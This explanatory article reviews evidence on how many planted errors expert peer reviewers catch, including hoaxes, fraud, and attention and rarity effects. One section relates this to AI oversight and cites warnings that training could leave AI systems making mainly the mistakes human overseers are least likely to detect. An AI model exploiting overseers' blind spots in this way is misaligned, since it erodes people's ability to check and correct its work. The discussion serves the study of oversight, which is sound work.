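# Planted errors, hoaxes and nonsense papers that got past expert reviewers

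## What do referees do, and what does a planted error test?

In peer review, a journal or conference asks outside experts to assess a paper before deciding whether to publish it. These experts, called referees, read the paper and advise the editor, usually without pay and without access to the raw data. Researchers have tested referees by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees report. Other people have sent journals absurd papers as hoaxes, or computer-generated text, and some scientists have published results they made up. Bad papers of all these kinds have got into print or onto conference programmes. How much we can learn about experts from any one case depends on whether anyone read the paper, who read it, and what that person could see.

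Drozdz and Ladomery (2024), in *The Peer Review Process*, trace peer review to 1731, when the editor of *Medical Essays and Observations* began sending copies of articles to people who knew the subject. The purpose then was to select articles rather than validate them, and selection is still a large part of the job. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, says review helps editors decide which manuscripts suit their journals, but acknowledges that people still debate its actual value. Drozdz and Ladomery say review must also keep out papers with serious scientific flaws, plagiarised papers and papers based on fake data.

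### From submission to publication

When a manuscript reaches a journal, the editorial staff check its format, and an editor then judges whether the content is suitable. If it is not, the editor turns the paper down without consulting any referee, which is called a desk rejection. This is common. In *Ask, and it shall be given you*, Bramley (2024) counted 122 randomised controlled trials (studies that assign patients to treatments by chance) submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* over nine months, of which the editors desk-rejected 44. Because no referee sees these papers, a bad paper rejected at this stage is evidence only about editors.

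For a paper that survives, the editor looks for referees who know the field and have a record of reviewing. Two is the generally accepted minimum. Referees who agree receive the manuscript, tables, figures and supplementary files in confidence. Some journals ask them to fill in a questionnaire, but they usually write a free-text report that lists major and minor points, and the editor works from that. The editor very rarely accepts a paper immediately, and more often rejects it or asks for minor or major revisions. If revisions are requested, the authors send back a new version with a letter answering the referees point by point. A paper that needed major changes often goes through another round, and there seems to be no general limit on the number of rounds.

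The referee's recommendation is only advice. Under the ICMJE guidance, an editor need not send a paper for review, need not follow the referees in either direction, and can reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity. So when a bad paper appears in print, a referee may have objected and the editor published it anyway. Referees can also disagree with each other. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which referees agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a paper deserved publication, and ratings of the same manuscript ran from unacceptable to excellent.

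Referees are volunteers with papers of their own to write. Drozdz and Ladomery describe a cycle in which researchers who are short of time stop reviewing and leave more work for the rest. They cite an estimate that a tenth of referees write half of all reviews.

### What a referee can see

A referee sees what the authors chose to write up, but mostly not the laboratory, the patients, the raw data or the computer code. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 commentary, gives the example of an epidemiologist who means to report a relative risk of 1.07, a 7% increase, but prints 1.70, a 70% increase. That error could end up in a later policy analysis. The commentary argues that ordinary review is unlikely to catch it, because referees seldom have the data or the code and would not realistically have time to work through them if they did.

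Some journals now require authors to share data or code during peer review. Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice*, read the policies of 275 journals in ecology and evolution and found that 22.6% required data and 20.7% required code. About 17% more provided for sharing data if a referee asked. In computing, according to *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), releasing code is often optional and referees still evaluate the manuscript rather than the code, so strong writing can make up for weak evidence. Even when referees have the code, they may not run it. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research* (Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2025), one of the 452 respondents, an engineer in India, plausibly blamed time pressure for being unwilling to run submitted code.

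The best evidence on how much difference seeing the data would make comes from *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020). Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials as they came in, looking for copied tables, impossible values and blocks of numbers that repeated down a spreadsheet. He judged that 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had patient-level spreadsheets contained false data, compared with 6 (2%) of the 373 for which he had only the manuscript and other documents.

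These two groups differ because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious, and the journal later requested them from authors in seven countries that submitted many papers. He alone judged whether the data were false. A fairer comparison covers all submissions before and after the journal began its routine requests in 2019. Between those periods, the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Choosing suspicious trials cannot explain that rise, although a change in how hard he looked might explain part of it. The spreadsheets did not make detection easy. In one, he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had invented the data.

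Referees lack data partly because nobody asks for them. Of the 68 trial manuscripts that Bramley later studied, 53 did not mention whether patient-level data were available, but the journal received the data for 59 when it requested them. Authors who want a journal to accept their paper have good reason to cooperate. In six cases, the request alone led authors to report mistakes in their manuscript.

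### Four kinds of test

In a planted-error trial, researchers take a plausible paper, put flaws into it and send it to referees. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) took a paper already accepted by the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, wrote eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 referees. Some of them received it as an ordinary request and did not know they were in a study. Of the 420, 221 returned a report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used 607 *BMJ* referees and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), a teaching study with trainee doctors, used five articles from the journal *Neurology*, each with ten planted errors, most of which broke published guidelines on how to report a study.

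The great advantage of this design is that the experimenters know how many flaws they planted and where. A report that describes one of them shows that someone read at least that part of the text attentively. In the two *BMJ* trials, the average referee reported roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors. However, the experimenters count only the errors they planted, so a referee gets no credit for finding faults the paper already had.

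A hoax is a deliberately bad or absurd paper that its authors, usually critics making a point about a journal or field, submit as real and later reveal. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* that proposed that quantum gravity is a social and linguistic construct. Such a paper has no agreed count of flaws, because its author means the whole argument to be worthless. Experts have read some hoaxes closely but not others. *Social Text* did not use academic peer review at the time and did not show Sokal's article to an outside physicist.

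Counting errors is meaningless in generated nonsense, because none of its sentences were meant to be correct. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT submitted a paper that their program SCIgen had assembled at random, and a conference accepted it although none of the three assigned referees had returned an opinion. A paper like this tests whether anyone read it, because any competent reader would stop within a page.

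Some cases fall between these types. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent 304 open-access publishers a dull, credible-looking paper containing errors that he thought any competent referee should spot. Of these, 157 accepted it. He knew what the flaws were, as in a planted-error trial, but he was testing journals, and an acceptance does not show that a referee had read the paper.

Fraud is different because nobody designs it as a test, so investigators have no list of what is false. They have to reconstruct it, often years later, and may never be certain that they have found everything. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), a proposal for protecting survey data against tampering, lists recent cases, including a Tilburg University social psychologist whose invented data may underlie up to 58 publications. In medicine, Carlisle showed in 2012 that the patient groups in one researcher's trials were very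 unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* (2026). Referees could have read each of those papers carefully and still passed it, because a referee normally sees one trial and, as Carlisle notes, establishing this kind of falsehood usually takes evidence from several.

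### Catch rate, verdict and false alarm

Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in a report of a drug trial and sends it to a referee, who lists three of them and recommends rejection. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that a referee reports, which here is 30%. The verdict is the recommendation to accept, revise or reject. This referee's verdict is right despite the low catch rate, because a paper with ten such errors should not be published.

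Suppose the report contains a fourth complaint, that the authors used the wrong statistical test, when the test was fine. That complaint is a false alarm, meaning a reported error that isn't one. Rejecting a sound paper is a more serious false alarm. Neither *BMJ* trial could measure how often referees do this, because every copy sent out had planted errors, and a referee who rejected everything would have given the right verdict each time.

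To find out whether errors change verdicts, a researcher needs to compare the flawed version with a clean one. Augusteijn and colleagues did this by asking 800 psychology academics and students to rate the quality of a study from its abstract. Some versions of the abstract contained a reporting error, a mismatch between the test statistic and the p-value, and others did not. The error made no difference to the ratings. We can't tell from the ratings whether people overlooked the mismatch or saw it and thought it trivial, and referees normally get much more than an abstract.

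A low catch rate may also mislead, because a referee who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. This probably explains some of the misses in planted-error trials, but not all of them, because Schroter and colleagues found that referees who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. The number of errors referees report can also differ from their recommendations in how it responds to a change in the review process. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, hiding the authors' names left the number of weaknesses that referees reported about the same but halved the odds that they would recommend rejection, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

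### Why this matters to people who plan the oversight of AI

Plans for keeping AI systems under control often depend on an overseer, a person who judges an AI system's work or answers questions used to train it. Like a referee, an overseer has to notice what is wrong with someone else's work, often with limited time and a partial view. *Confirmation bias* (2026) says "scalable oversight" aims to let people check the output of models more capable than they are, and warns that human biases can lead to systematic errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training could leave AI systems making mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Some proposals use many overseers at once. In an amplification tree, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies or models of themselves, who may do the same in turn. The best-known version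 is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Paul Christiano explains it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) through a man called Hugh, who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Each Hugh must decide whether to rely on the answers he gets, and a flaw he misses can pass into his own answer and on to whoever asked him.

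## How many planted errors do expert referees find?

Experimenters put planted errors in the manuscript itself, so a referee can find them without the raw data or the code. The best-known figures for how many of these errors referees report come from three experiments at medical journals, the two *BMJ* trials and one at an emergency medicine journal. Referees caught a similar share of the errors in all three. In the emergency medicine experiment and the larger *BMJ* trial, most referees still correctly advised the editor to reject the paper.

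### What the researchers planted

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, tested whether a journal could use a fake manuscript to assess its referees. They invented a double-blind trial in which patients with acute migraine received either propranolol or a placebo. According to the manuscript, propranolol reduced the pain. The researchers put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the text, sent it to all 262 referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and got back 203 reviews.

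Godlee and her two colleagues instead wanted to know whether referees do better work when they cannot see who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They divided their 420 referees at random into five groups. Two groups received the paper without the authors' names and two received it with them. In each pair, the researchers asked one group to sign its reports and the other not to. The fifth group saw the authors' names and did not have to sign, but did not know about the study. The researchers could compare it with the group that worked under the same conditions but did know, to see whether people review differently when they know they are being tested.

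The largest experiment was a trial of training for referees. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports its main results, and the same team published a breakdown by type of error four years later. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and changed the titles, then planted errors. All three papers compared ways of organising clinical work. The researchers chose this subject because it applies to every area of health care, so no referee would be completely unfamiliar with it. They assessed 1,256 *BMJ* referees for the trial, and just under half agreed to take part.

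These referees knew the papers were part of a study. They had three weeks for each one and received the journal's usual guidance. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

Researchers have to decide whether a vague complaint in a report counts as finding a planted error. In the training trial, two researchers judged every report separately, without knowing who had written it or whether that referee had been trained. Their counts agreed closely (the intraclass correlation was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so one lenient or strict marker had little effect on the trial's catch rates.

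Some referees searched the literature and found the published articles that the disguised papers came from. A few of them assumed the work must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Schroter and colleagues did not think this affected the overall results enough to matter.

### How many errors the referees reported

Baxt and colleagues broke down their results by what each referee recommended. Four of the 203 made no recommendation.

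| Recommendation | Referees | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average, the 199 referees in the table caught about 34% of the major errors, or between three and four of the ten, and about 23% of the minor errors.

In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, the 221 referees who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The researchers' summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997) gives the range as none to five, so even the best referee missed three. Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, adds in his editorial *Peer review* (1997) that 16% of the referees, about 35 people, found none.

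Asking referees to sign their reports made no significant difference to these numbers, and neither did hiding the authors' names. Referees who could not see the names reported an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they had to sign and 2.1 if they did not. For those who could see the names, the averages were 1.8 and 1.9. With only about 44 reports per group, the study could have missed a small effect, but no group came close to finding half of the weaknesses.

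In Godlee and colleagues' study, the group that did not know about the study performed much like the others. This helps in interpreting the training trial, in which everyone knew. Schroter and colleagues mention that people might try harder when they know someone will mark their work, or less hard because no author is waiting for the result. If either effect were large, Godlee and colleagues would probably have seen some sign of it.

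In the training trial, referees reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. This rise does not show steady improvement with practice, because two of the three groups had received training by the time they saw the second paper, and the weaker referees were more likely to have left. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it. Those who stayed had found 2.67, so their average of 2.71 on the second paper was barely an improvement.

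Referees varied a great deal around these averages. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026), a study of AI tools for checking trial reports, cites the nine-error experiment and reports that nearly a quarter of referees identified one error or none. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every referee had had the same 29% chance of reporting each of the nine errors, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 1.4. So some referees did tend to report more errors than others, although this may reflect effort as much as skill.

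Haste does not seem to explain most of the misses. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review, reports that referees in the training trial averaged just under two hours per paper. That is long enough to read a short medical article more than once.

The three catch rates are close together, but they depend on how obvious the experimenters made the errors and which ones they called major. Subtler errors would presumably have led to a lower rate, so the results don't show that experts generally find a third of the errors in a paper. The experiments are also not entirely independent, because two of them took place at the *BMJ* and Godlee worked on both. All the papers described medical research.

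### Which errors they missed

Biased randomisation was the error that referees in the training trial reported most often in each of the three papers, according to the 2008 analysis by Schroter and colleagues. If the people running a trial can influence who gets which treatment, they may put healthier patients into one group, and a difference in outcome may then have nothing to do with the treatment. Yet fewer than 40% of the referees who did not reject a paper mentioned even this error, and only a little over 60% of those who did reject one.

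Referees did worse on errors about the context of a study, such as the justification for doing it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that referees will detect most major errors, and they single out errors of this kind. One likely reason is that a referee can recognise bad randomisation from general training in research methods, but has to know the earlier research to see that a study was unnecessary. The papers were on topics chosen to be accessible to everyone, so probably few of the referees were specialists in them.

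Lack of specialist knowledge is a less convincing explanation for why 68% of the migraine paper's referees failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions. To find this error, they only had to compare the two. It is also the error that would matter most to a doctor reading the paper, because the doctor would act on the conclusions.

The lower catch rate for minor errors in the migraine paper is hard to interpret, because referees who want a paper rejected may well decide not to mention a small inconsistency they noticed. In the training trial, the researchers concentrated on major errors and found that adding the minor ones to the total did not change the results.

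### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues offered one group of referees a full day's workshop on what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group worked at home through a posted package, with exercises and a CD-ROM based on the workshop. A third group got no training. In both trained groups, about four-fifths of the referees who gave an opinion expected their reviews to improve.

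| Group | Major errors reported, second paper | Advised rejection, second paper | Major errors reported, third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

On the second paper, training helped referees find about one more of the nine errors. The 95% confidence interval for the self-taught group's advantage was 0.65 to 1.37 errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even after training, the average referee missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

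Six months later, the trained groups were still ahead on the third paper, but by less, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the referees' starting scores and the number of comparisons. The trained referees hadn't obviously forgotten what they had learned, since they reported slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second. The gap narrowed because the number reported by untrained referees rose by more. The papers were different, so we can't tell whether the untrained referees had learned from practice or found the third paper easier.

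Training was associated with referees' recommendations for longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group advised rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, about the same gap as before. This looks like an improvement, since all the papers deserved rejection, but the course may also have made referees harsher in general. The researchers could not check this because they had not included unaltered papers.

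Editors also scored the quality of the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the self-taught group averaged 2.85 and the untrained group 2.56. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, so they did not recommend the training. The 2016 systematic review combined this trial with three others, which tested training, mentoring or feedback from editors at another journal. It found no overall effect on the quality of reports, although the results varied widely between trials.

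Smith, who had worked on the training trial, suggested in *Peer review* (2006) that the choice of participants might be part of the problem. Most of the referees had been reviewing for a long time, and younger ones might have had fewer habits to unlearn. He also accepted that longer or better training might help, since the trial had tested only one day of training.

### Incomplete lists and correct verdicts

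The typical referee in these experiments missed most of the serious errors but still gave the editor the right advice, which was to reject the paper. Of the 199 who gave a verdict on the migraine paper, 59% advised rejection, 34% asked for revisions and fewer than 8% would have accepted it. In the training trial, 70% of the referees who stayed in the study and 58% of those who later dropped out advised rejecting the first paper, which they reviewed before any training.

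These findings are consistent, because a referee needs only one or two good reasons to reject a paper. In the table of results from the migraine paper, referees who advised rejection reported more than twice as many major errors as those who advised acceptance. Presumably people who noticed more errors thought less of the paper, but referees who disliked the paper early on may also have looked for more reasons to reject it.

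The high rejection rates depend on how bad these papers were. Suppose again that a referee has a 29% chance of spotting any particular major error, and that spotting one doesn't change the chance of spotting another. The referee then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a paper with nine, compared with 29% in a paper with only one. Real referees are less regular than this, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion still holds. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the *BMJ* would not usually send its referees papers of such poor quality. For an otherwise good paper with a single fatal flaw, the catch rate is a better guide than the rejection rate in these trials.

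The catch rate also matters when a referee asks for revisions, as a third did with the migraine paper. Those 67 referees pointed out an average of three of the ten major errors. If the authors corrected only those three, the revised paper would still contain seven. The referee might notice more of them on a second reading, or might only check the requested changes.

### Do referees stop once they have condemned a paper?

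Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some referees may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. They add that this would probably have affected all three groups equally. If so, the comparison between trained and untrained referees still holds, but the catch rate would be too low in every group.

At least one referee says she did this. In 2015 Smith, who had left the *BMJ* by then, published an article in *Times Higher Education* arguing that peer review has little if any benefit, and cited the experiment with eight planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of the referees and had not known the paper was part of an experiment. As she remembered it, she told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to go through it in more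 detail if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She was sure that many others would also "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get on with their work. In her view, the *BMJ* had treated reviewing as the technical job of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement.

Smith answered that she had no evidence about what the other referees did, and that as far as he could remember she was wrong about them. He also pointed out that the *BMJ* had run similar studies more than once, and that some of the planted errors were errors of interpretation. The last point fairly answers her complaint about technical error-spotting. But she was guessing that the other referees stopped early, and he disputed this only from memory.

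Smith's memory of the details was not entirely reliable. In the 2015 article he described a 600-word paper that the *BMJ* had sent to 300 referees, a fifth of whom found no errors. Godlee and her colleagues had sent their paper to 420 people and received 221 reports, and Smith's editorial at the time had put the share who found no errors at 16%. Neither that editorial nor the researchers' summary for the congress mentions a length of 600 words. His early and late accounts agree on the main finding, a median of two errors found and a maximum of five. But the 2015 article leaves out that nearly half of the referees never replied, and the 1998 paper is the better source for the figures.

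Greenhalgh's letter is good evidence that some experts stop early, but her own report cannot have lowered the average much. If the three flaws she listed were among the eight the researchers planted, she scored above the median. If everyone had stopped after three, the average would have been three, but it was two. Stopping early also doesn't easily explain the 16% who reported none of the planted weaknesses, unless they had condemned the paper for faults that were already in it.

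Referees who did not recommend rejection provide a better test of how many errors referees notice. Those who recommended revision had good reason to list every error they noticed, since the authors would rely on that list. In the migraine experiment they reported 29.6% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17.3%. In the training trial, most of the referees who did not reject a paper did not mention its biased randomisation. Probably few of them had noticed it and kept quiet.

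Referees who recommend acceptance or revision do so partly because they noticed fewer errors, so their catch rate will be lower than a typical referee's. Those who recommend rejection may have noticed more errors than they wrote down. We cannot take either group's figure as the true rate.

We can, however, calculate the largest difference that early stopping could have made. Suppose that all 117 referees who advised rejecting the migraine paper noticed all ten major errors but wrote down only about four, and that everyone else reported whatever they noticed. The average referee would then have noticed about 70% of the major errors, rather than the 34% they reported. This assumption is very generous to the referees. About 138 of the 203 reviews showed no sign that the referee had realised that the results did not support the conclusions. Only 86 reviews came from referees who did not advise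 rejection, so at least 52 of the 117 who did must have left this error out, although it was reason enough on its own to reject the paper. Some of them may have seen it and thought they had already said enough, but it seems unlikely that all of them did, and the true figure is probably much closer to 34% than to 70%.

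## What makes referees miss errors, and what helps?

Referees probably didn't notice most of the planted errors they didn't report. Whether they noticed an error might depend on what they expected of the paper, what else they were concentrating on, or how long they spent reading. Researchers have tested some of these explanations on referees. The best experiments on the others used radiologists, or volunteers searching pictures on a screen, so those results apply to peer review only by analogy.

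### Expectation

A referee who welcomes a paper's result may check the paper less carefully. Emerson, Warme and colleagues tested this in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having a joint replacement or spine surgery. Every patient supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half, chosen at random, continued for another 24 hours. They wrote two versions of the manuscript, identical except that one treatment worked better in one version and there was no clear difference in the other. Surgeons were debating which treatment to use, so either result would have been of interest. Both versions contained the same five planted errors, which according to Science News' *Journal bias* were subtle enough to require careful reading by a trained referee.

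The researchers randomly assigned 238 referees of two orthopaedic journals to one of the two versions and got back 210 reviews. The referees knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but nobody told them when it arrived. Those who read the positive version reported an average of 0.41 of the five errors, compared with 0.85 for the other version. The positive version's readers also scored its methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two methods sections were identical. Of these readers, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% for the other version.

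The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) lists the verdicts, the errors and the methods scores as three forms of bias, but they may have a single cause. A referee who finds a null result dull and wants to reject the paper needs reasons, and may search the methods for them.

Doubling the catch rate is a large effect, but even the referees who read the no-difference version missed 83% of the errors, so a welcome result cannot be the main reason referees miss errors. Hardly anyone rejected Emerson and colleagues' paper, which was well designed apart from a few subtle flaws, whereas most referees in the *BMJ* training trial rejected papers with nine major errors.

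Most of the difference in verdicts came from one journal. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Evidence from real submissions is weaker still. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that submitted manuscripts with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.88. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes a preference as strong as the one Emerson and colleagues found, a ratio of about 1.2.

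A paper's language can create expectations too. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian referees received the same paper either in English or in their own language. Those who read it in English thought it was stronger and more often missed the errors Riis had planted.

One remedy is to hide the results from referees until they have judged the methods. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* discusses this approach for psychology. Hiding the results should prevent the bias that Emerson and colleagues found, but somebody would still have to read them later, because a referee who sees only the methods cannot notice conclusions that don't follow from the results, like those in the migraine paper.

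### Attention

People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. In 2013 the psychologists Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of these 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training who tried the same task also missed it.

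In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) review this experiment and 13 other papers on the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. They criticize Drew and colleagues for not specifying exactly which answers counted as noticing the gorilla. A gorilla is also irrelevant to a patient's health, so missing one may do no harm. In a later, more worrying experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the lymph nodes.

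Expertise doesn't reliably keep people from missing things. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They think the analysts had learned to filter out whatever didn't help them match prints. But Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which a third of experienced police officers failed to see a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Experience may help people notice things relevant to their job, like a gun, and ignore everything else.

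This suggests that what referees notice depends on what they think they are looking for. A statistician checking the analysis could easily miss a false statement about earlier research. Hults and colleagues also describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of the patients. Two other radiologists, who knew to look for that kind of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

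Noticing one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to notice another in the same image. If referees are similar, one who finds a fatal flaw early might write down fewer of the remaining errors, as Greenhalgh described, and also notice fewer of them.

### Rarity

A referee may review dozens of papers without knowingly encountering one with invented data or a flaw that invalidates its main result. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are bad at finding things they seldom encounter. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures that looked somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

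The gap can be wider for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep finding nothing give up their search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often saw the target just after pressing the wrong key. They gave half of their 20 volunteers an extra key that reversed their previous answer. When targets appeared in 2% of pictures, volunteers without this key missed 31% of the targets, and those with it missed 10%. Among volunteers with the key,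 rarity had no statistically significant effect on how often they missed targets.

Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, whereas referees can reread a paper and change their minds. But rarity also seems to affect experts who take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 specialists over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that only about 1% of all the mammograms the specialists read showed cancer. The specialists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

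The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the later session, the specialists knew they were taking part in a study and had no other patients to see. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder when they think a real patient's health depends on them, so lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the result. The specialists also had a slightly lower false alarm rate in the clinic (20%) than in the later session (27%). The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they think is rare.

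A planted-error trial is more like the later session than the clinic, because the papers contain many errors and, in the training trial, the referees knew they were part of a study. If rarity affects reading as it affects visual search, referees would miss a single fatal flaw in an ordinary submission more often than the trials suggest. None of these visual experiments used manuscripts, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

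Referees can also think a flaw is rare when it isn't. Referees who had never seen patient-level data would have had little reason to suspect how many of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* contained data that Carlisle judged to be false.

This kind of miss is hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people occasional bursts of pictures with frequent targets and telling them how they had done, but it also made them raise more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success when they scattered known targets among the pictures and told people afterwards whether they had been right, but the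 benefit depended on how closely the known targets matched the real ones. A journal could try something similar by sending referees flawed papers and showing them what they had missed, but practice at spotting biased randomisation might not help anyone spot invented data.

### Time and difficulty

Most figures for how long a review takes come from referees' own estimates. *A billion-dollar donation*, a study of what peer review costs in researchers' time, cites surveys that put the typical review at 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide for librarians, gives a lower average of 2.7 hours at a public health journal. In *Discovery Stack Pilot* (2026), a trial of a new review model, referees estimated that each full review took them 3.5 hours. Referees in the *BMJ* training trial were even quicker, but the papers they reviewed were probably easier to follow than a specialist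 article.

There is little good evidence on whether referees who spend longer on a review find more errors. The librarians' guide cites one study in which reviews that took at least four hours were better, and another in which quality stopped improving after three hours. Both findings are correlations, and a conscientious referee may spend longer and also do better work for other reasons. Another study looked for predictors of good reviewing and found that no particular training or experience helped, but Kulstad (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, pointed out that it left out how much time referees spent.

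The length of a review is only a rough guide to how well the referee understood the paper. *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences* asked authors to judge how well each referee had understood their paper. About 60% of the reviews that missed major points were half a page or less, compared with 41% of those that showed perfect understanding. The survey covered only authors whose papers had been accepted, and they may not have been the best judges of their own mistakes.

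In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of one published trial report for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true. The report contained at least 39, none of them planted. On average, readers missed about 95% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Readers who spent longer tended to find more, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The correlation between the number of discrepancies readers found and the number of papers they had published was even weaker, at 0.13.

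The researchers chose an article with an unusual number of contradictions, so we can't use their result to estimate how many errors ordinary papers contain. But it shows that readers can miss nearly everything even when they know there are errors to find and have no other task. That is hard to explain by readers not expecting errors or by errors being rare. To find a contradiction between two tables, a reader has to think of comparing those particular numbers, and a paper with a few hundred numbers has thousands of possible comparisons. Telling the radiologists what lesion to look for worked well partly because they could recognise it on sight.

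### What has improved reviews in trials

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials at medical journals, found no overall benefit from training referees.

| Change to peer review | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training, mentoring or feedback for referees | 5 | No effect on the quality of their reports |
| Giving referees a checklist | 2 | No effect on the final manuscript |
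| Adding a statistical referee | 2 | Final manuscript better by 0.58 standard deviations |
| Telling referees that others will learn their names | 7 | Reports better by 0.14 standard deviations |
| Hiding the authors' names | 6 | No effect on the quality of reports |

The standard deviation measures how much papers or reports usually differ in quality. A gain of 0.58 is fairly large, while an editor might not notice a gain of 0.14. Referees who knew their names would be revealed also had 44% lower odds of recommending rejection, perhaps because they were reluctant to make enemies.

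Most of these trials scored how thorough a referee's report was, or how clearly and completely the final paper described the research, rather than counting errors. A paper could score well on the second scale even if the research was bad. Only seven of the trials had appeared since 2004. *The present and future of peer review* says they are hard to run, partly because journals have to agree to assign submissions to different treatment at random and some scientists dislike having their work audited.

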